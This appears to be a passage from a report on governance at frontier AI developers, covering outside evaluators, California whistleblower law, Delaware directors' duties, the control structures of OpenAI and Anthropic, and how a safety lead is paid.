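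METR's detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, published in late August, shows what such access can produce. Korbak credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident. In October, Anthropic said it would give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools. OpenAI described a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had assessed its safety systems. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR.

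These evaluators can tell directors, and often the public, that a company's safety case is weak, but they can't stop a release. Like other outside testers, they depend on the developer for access, and the developer can restrict what they publish. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from the pilot, and the November agreements let OpenAI remove confidential information and request delays. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

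Anthropic also told its employees not to share information with METR about certain subjects, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. This worry is reasonable, since a leaked design could help competitors or hostile governments. But the dismissed researchers were concerned about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the design can study that danger only indirectly.

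Evaluators also need employees to be candid with them. Wang said she feared employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Larkfield could reduce this fear by letting employees share anything within the evaluator's remit unless it appears on a short written list of exceptions. If a manager believed someone had shared too much, the board committee could hear both sides before any punishment. The evaluator would also need a private way to tell the committee that employees had stopped talking.

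### California's protection for staff who report risks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers. It covers staff whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

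The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who made a report, and inform their directors and officers of reports at least quarterly. A report that accuses an officer or director does not go to that person.

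If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This protection is valuable because employees seldom see the company's private discussions. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

The Act would probably protect a Larkfield tester who told the attorney general that the company had launched a model without the safeguards its own framework required, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. Protection is less certain for a tester who reported only that 30 volunteers were too few, because Larkfield would have broken no rule and a result that might be zero may not amount to a specific and substantial danger. A product engineer who happened to see an alarming result might also fall outside this part of the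 Act, though older California laws protect any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government.

The Act's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators. An employee would be protected for warning a superior, if the warning met the Act's conditions, but not for giving the same information to an outside evaluator such as METR. Adding evaluators whom the developer has invited to the list would fill this gap without protecting people who send secrets to anyone they choose.

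The attorney general's office, which is on the list, has shown it is willing to act. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and put growth before safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The suit relies on laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, so it doesn't test the protection for employees.

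### Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals, objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening its safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he believes this method guarantees occasional failures, which will become more serious as models become more capable. He attributed the practice to what he called "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

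Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that he wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and new science to show, before anyone builds more capable models, that they will behave safely when nobody is watching. Tom's Hardware reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but the pace of work made this next to impossible.

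Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argue for wide access to AI by comparing it to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving them. The Los Angeles Times quotes their view that wide access lets more of the world help build such protections. The comparison works for harms that are small and frequent enough to learn from, but it works badly for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because even the first failure could be disastrous.

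A safety lead with a veto and a line to the board may still rarely use either if their colleagues all expect to fix problems after release. Directors who share that expectation will see each objection as excessive. New reporting lines are unlikely to change this, but appointing directors with experience in aviation or nuclear power might.

### Where a better reporting line would have helped

The table covers a direct reporting line from safety staff to a board committee that can stop a launch and whose approval is required to dismiss the safety lead.

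| Failure | What the line could have changed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a review | Directors could have heard about the test in India sooner | Microsoft could still have run it |
| Pressure to change roles | Thiokol's engineers could have taken their objection past their managers | Someone would have had to listen that night |
| Sidelining | Directors at HBOS and Lehman could have questioned weak controls | Directors might have wanted the same growth |
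| Starvation | Leike could have asked directors to enforce the promise | The promise would still have been vague |
| Blurred responsibility | Very little | Each person could still rely on the other |
| Capture | Very little | The safety lead would have no objection to report |
| Removal | The committee could have examined the evidence for a dismissal | Staff could still fear more subtle punishments |

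The second reporting line would probably have helped most with starvation and removal, because directors could reverse either decision and would usually have time to do so. It would have helped less at Thiokol, where the engineers had one evening to object. A second superior could even blur responsibility further by adding another person whom others might assume was checking.

### Releases that safety concerns delayed

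These cases give a distorted picture, because failures are more likely than successes to become public. If a safety lead persuades a commercial head to wait three weeks, neither has much reason to tell a journalist. Suppose outsiders learn of 80% of failures but only 10% of successes. Ten failures and twenty successes would then produce, on average, a public record of eight failures and two successes. Nobody knows the real percentages, so counting publicized failures can't show how often these arrangements work.

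Some delays have become public. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version until November for fear of misuse. Some researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger. In 2022, OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts for six months of careful testing on GPT-4. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Also in 2022, Microsoft tested the same model on the public in India without waiting for a careful review.

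In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of an open-weight OpenAI model, saying that the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released it in August. In May 2025, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Opus 4 without delaying it. The company launched the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, although it had not established that the safeguards were needed.

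OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in November 2026 are more recent examples. Caution can impress customers and regulators, which gives companies a reason to publicise such decisions, so the public successes may not be typical either. In most of these cases the chief executive supported or announced the delay, so we can't tell from them whether a safety lead had to overcome opposition. The joint board did not approve two of the three changes to GPT-4, which is closer to an example of a reviewer holding something back. The public learned of this only because a director discovered that she had been told all three had been approved.

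## How duties to shareholders change the incentives

A chief executive who delays a model has to defend the decision to the directors, and in most companies shareholders elect the directors. If the shares trade on a stock exchange, investors also react within minutes of the announcement. Anthropic has faced this pressure since 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq. They opened at $111.50, about a third above the offer price of $83, which valued the company at around $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

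A long delay would worry Anthropic's suppliers and lenders as well as its shareholders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and must pay $69.8 billion of it within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic would be bound by its purchase and lease contracts under any voting arrangement. However, it had a large cushion of about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale.

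### What directors owe, and to whom

Delaware law governs the duties of directors at many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider others' interests only as a means to that end. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) takes this summary from a July 2026 decision of the state's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about directors' duties.

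This duty does not oblige an ordinary company to launch. Courts normally defer to decisions that directors make in good faith, with adequate information and no personal interest in the outcome. Larkfield's directors could approve six more weeks of testing on the grounds that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation. Their decision would be harder to defend if they announced that the delay would never benefit shareholders but was right for the public.

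Directors of a public benefit corporation could give that second reason. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding document. In the July case, the directors of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, had approved a rescue that raised two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the shareholders' suit. It held that the directors did not have to seek the highest price for shareholders, although an ordinary company's directors would have to when selling control.

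The law protects directors' balancing decisions, whether to launch or to delay, if those decisions are informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve them. If Larkfield were a public benefit corporation, its directors could therefore read the trial results, consider the danger to the public and still choose the revenue. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions, so a director with a fortune in Larkfield shares could count as disinterested.

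Any shareholder of an ordinary company can sue its directors on the company's behalf, but must usually ask the board to sue first or show why asking would be futile. To challenge how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against the public interest, shareholders must together own 2% of its shares or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Members of the public cannot bring this kind of suit. Someone injured with a model's help might sue Anthropic over the injury, but could not sue its directors for giving too little weight to the public interest.

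### The duty to watch for danger

Another part of Delaware law pushes directors towards caution. Under a 1996 decision about the healthcare company Caremark, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Until 2019, courts dismissed most suits alleging that directors had breached these duties.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Blue Bell's whole business depended on safe ice cream, but its board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but nothing in the minutes indicated that the directors had heard about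 them. Blue Bell pointed out that regulators had inspected it, but the court replied that this did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the directors. Shareholders also alleged that the board had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, so the directors' own losses were small.

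Dangerous misuse is probably as central to a company that sells frontier models as listeria was to Blue Bell, so these cases give directors a legal reason to want the second reporting line. A board that hears about safety only when the chief executive chooses to mention it looks much like Boeing's. The cases don't require the board to make good decisions. Shareholders must show bad faith, and directors who discussed the safety lead's objections for an hour and then approved the launch would probably not be liable. Courts have also been more willing to let suits proceed when the danger involved breaking the law than when it was an ordinary business risk. Under California's Act, a large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, which moves some AI risks into the first category.

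In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The judge ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and report serious warning signs upward. He later dismissed the claims against the company's directors, who had responded to the problem.

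If Larkfield's safety lead is an officer, deliberately hiding a serious danger from superiors could be a breach of duty. This may make it easier to speak up, since "I have to report this" is less of a personal challenge to a chief executive than "I think you're wrong". A score of 8 points from 30 volunteers might not count as a serious warning sign, but evidence that someone had rerun the test with easier settings probably would.

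### The Foundation's control of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's for-profit business, which is a public benefit corporation. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove any of them. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote. Those shareholders have little reason to do so, because the Foundation chooses the replacements.

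OpenAI agreed to this structure with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. Under its most unusual term, directors deciding safety and security issues must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) specifies that they may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Under the same rule, Larkfield's directors would have to ignore the $30 million cost of a six-week delay. OpenAI's charter also protects officers from liability for helping directors comply, so a shareholder would struggle to sue a safety lead for urging the board to delay.

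However, the rule applies to directors, while the chief executive or a delegate makes the initial release decision. Someone also has to decide which issues concern safety. Stopping a dangerous model clearly does, but someone could treat a cut in the testing budget as an ordinary financial decision. The mission does not always favour caution either. A director might sincerely believe that humanity benefits from earlier access to a model, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

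The attorneys general can check on some of this. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet that office every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or control. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the terms. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, means or political influence to protect the mission. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests that the state does not lack the will, although the suit relies on other laws.

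The Foundation may not be independent of the company it controls. At first, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so overruling the company would often have meant overruling their own decisions. The terms required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and the chair of the safety committee that can halt releases is barred from the company's board. The Foundation also owned 26% of the company after the restructuring, so it would lose money if a delay lowered the company's value.

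Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Its dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but he was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable shares. The nonprofit's directors had legal control but could not run the company without its staff.

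Fried and Reiter think that directors like these can do too much as well as too little. They point out that Altman's dismissal put investors at risk, and that several safety-minded researchers left after his return. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors could overrule the parent company, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors moved to end a licence for sales in Israel, and Unilever responded by letting the licensee sell there permanently. Two cases are too few to tell how often such arrangements backfire, but in both the directors underestimated people whose cooperation they needed.

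The Not For Private Gain campaign had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still called the result contrary to the company's charitable purpose, but much better than the original plan, mainly because of the rule on what directors may consider.

### The trust and the founders at Anthropic

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Public shareholders cannot outvote either group. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly control one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can direct it.

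The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can only elect and remove directors, who can then dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 the trust could not remove any other employee either, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports. If a safety lead asked the trustees for help two weeks before a launch, the trustees would have to persuade directors to intervene, or replace those directors, before the launch.

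The trust's majority on the board is also less independent than it sounds. Fried and Reiter list four directors the trust had appointed as of April 2026, including Daniela Amodei. If she had sided with her brother, the trust's other appointees would have had three of the seven votes.

Another doubt is whether the trustees know enough about AI safety. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in mid-2026 that the trustees were the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, the foreign policy expert Richard Fontaine and the economist Ben Bernanke. Kingston thought their expertise covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of losing control of AI less well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees may be able to rely on other people's technical knowledge, since Anthropic's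 policy lets them demand an outside review, but they have to know when to ask for one.

Before Anthropic went public, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". They expected it to restrain unreasonable trustees, but doubted that investors would use it when humanity was really at risk. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic is well protected from impatient outside investors but much less protected from its own founders.

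Anthropic also set up a board committee on safety and risk. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to show regulators that a product is safe before selling it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed publicly for its listing on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, including possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. Investors who bought shares after that warning will find it hard to argue that Anthropic deceived them if it later delays an opportunity,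 which helps a safety lead who asks for a delay.

Anthropic gave investors reasons to expect frequent launches. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of the filing in which the company said that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. In the draft, Anthropic also called the returns on its safety spending unclear and did not disclose the amount. It had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

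On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced the pause in releasing new advanced models. This is good evidence that a newly listed developer can still choose to wait. But Anthropic had just raised about $80 billion, so pausing was easier than it would be after several disappointing quarters.

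### A unit of Google and a founder's company

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own. It belongs to Alphabet, whose chief executive can replace DeepMind's head. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. But belonging to a large company has advantages for safety. Advertising provides most of Alphabet's revenue, so a delayed model release threatens a smaller part of the business than it would at Anthropic.

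Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes. A safety lead who loses an argument with him has no one higher to appeal to, because Zuckerberg can replace any director who takes the safety lead's side. He could choose to accept a lower share price for the sake of safety, but other shareholders can't make him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety. The investors without control were more cautious in that dispute, and for years Meta had resisted shareholders' attempts to raise such issues at annual meetings.

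| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can remove the safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company | Shareholders | The board | Usually the chief executive |
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The board | Not stated; probably management |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four of seven; the founders' share decides the rest | The board | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom its two founders hold most votes | Alphabet's chief executive | Not stated; probably management |
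| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | The board in law, but nobody against his will | Not stated; probably management |

None of the four developers appears to have published a rule requiring the board's consent to dismiss the safety lead. The governance structures at OpenAI and Anthropic protect the mission from investors, but the safety lead's job is about as secure as it would be at any other company.

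### Paying the safety lead

AI developers commonly pay senior staff partly in shares. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 billion and its safety lead owns $20 million of its shares. A six-week delay that costs the company $30 million cuts the share price by 2%, so the safety lead loses $400,000. If launching now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, the safety lead's expected loss from launching is only $200,000. The safety lead does better financially by launching unless the chance of disaster is above 2%. If the disaster would do $10 billion of harm, delay is better for society whenever the chance is above 0.3%, so between 0.3% and 2% the safety lead's financial interest conflicts with the public interest.

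The sums can be far larger at a real developer. Jared Kaplan, who was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in December 2025, held about 242 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express, whose count includes some options. At the offer price they were worth about $20 billion, so a 2% fall would cost him $400 million on paper. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would reduce his own loss to $80 million. Someone that rich may care less about losing $80 million than Larkfield's safety lead does about losing $400,000.

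The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why strong rewards can be harmful in such a job. In their model, an employee has one task the employer can measure and another it can't. The employee does some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, out of interest or conscience, but a reward for the measured task draws effort away from it. The best reward for the measured task is (B₁ − kB₂)/D, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. D is at least 1 and grows as the measurement becomes noisier or the employee more risk-averse.

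At Larkfield, anyone can see whether a model launched on time, but not how hard the safety lead looked for unexpected dangers. Suppose each extra hour spent on meeting the date takes half an hour from that search. If an hour of either is worth one unit, the net gain from the extra hour is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units, half what it would be if the safety lead had only the schedule to think about. If an hour of searching is worth three units instead, the extra hour produces a net loss of 0.5 units, so Larkfield should pay no bonus for punctuality. Shares have a similar effect to such a bonus because investors notice a late launch immediately but notice an undiscovered danger only after something goes wrong.

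Holmström and Milgrom also found that it can help to put easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and harder-to-measure tasks in another with weak rewards. This is another argument for separating safety from product. Berg's bank did something similar when it put its risk managers on fixed salaries.

The table compares several ways of paying Larkfield's safety lead.

| Pay | Loss from the delay | Expected loss from launching | Main weakness |
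|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million in shares, free to sell | $400,000 | $200,000, or nothing if the safety lead sells in time | Rewards launching |
| The same shares, locked for five years | Little if the price recovers; $400,000 if it never does | $200,000 | Fails if competitors keep the lost customers |
| Fixed salary | None | None while the company survives | Doesn't reward a thorough search |
| Bonus set by a board committee | Whatever the committee decides | Whatever the committee decides | Members may prefer an agreeable safety lead |

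European banking law combines these methods. Under a 2013 directive, banks must pay risk and compliance staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how the units they check perform. A board committee directly oversees the pay of the most senior risk and compliance staff. For staff who take or control major risks, banks must also defer at least 40% of bonuses for several years.

Berg's results support the salary, but the evidence on deferral is mixed. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that between 2000 and 2008 top executives took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman Brothers. A long lock-up would have limited these withdrawals. But Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives' interests were most closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, even though those executives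 lost a great deal on shares they still held. In an experiment with Indian loan officers, Shawn Cole and colleagues found that rewards for good decisions made the officers examine applications more carefully, but deferring the money weakened the effect.

A good salary set by a board committee seems the safest choice for the person who judges a launch. The committee could set it as a percentage of the commercial head's pay, so the safety lead doesn't lose standing by giving up shares. Larkfield might still struggle to hire, because a competitor could offer the same person $20 million in equity. Changing one person's pay would not have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023, when much of the workforce had shares to protect.

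### When shareholders want caution

Shareholders also lose money in accidents. Blue Bell had to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its staff. Its owners would have done better to pay for proper testing. In its filing, Anthropic mentions the "significant expense" of withdrawing or retraining a model whose dangers emerge after release, as The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes.

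A public listing can also strengthen a safety lead's position, because a company can face a fraud case if it misleads investors about safety. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors about the 737 MAX. An executive who is about to tell the market that a model is safe has good reason to ask whether the safety lead has disagreed in writing. Fear of a fraud case may also lead companies to put less in writing, so a developer should require a memo from the safety lead before every launch.

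These pressures work well when victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay for it. Harm from a coding model that deletes customers' files would meet both conditions, and so might the harms alleged in the wrongful death suits against OpenAI that Fortune (2026) mentions. The company's size also matters. A 1% chance of $10 billion of harm would not justify a $30 million delay for Larkfield's shareholders, because Larkfield would go bankrupt before paying for most of the harm. Alphabet could pay in full, so the same delay would be a good investment for its shareholders.

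Shareholders' fear of losses would be far too weak a restraint on a developer whose model could help start an epidemic that killed millions of people. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders, no developer could pay for it, and investigators might never learn which model was involved. Other developers would also suffer. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring public hostility and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. Its shareholders therefore want competitors to be careful, but a competitor has little reason to consider Anthropic's losses.

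Many investors own shares in hundreds of companies, so a disaster caused by one company would also hurt their other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should therefore consider the harm their company does to its shareholders' other investments. The Court of Chancery rejected the argument, holding that directors of an ordinary company owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company. Larkfield's directors would therefore have no duty to consider the damage a dangerous launch could do to shareholders' other investments, even if most shareholders could lose more on those investments than they gained from the launch.
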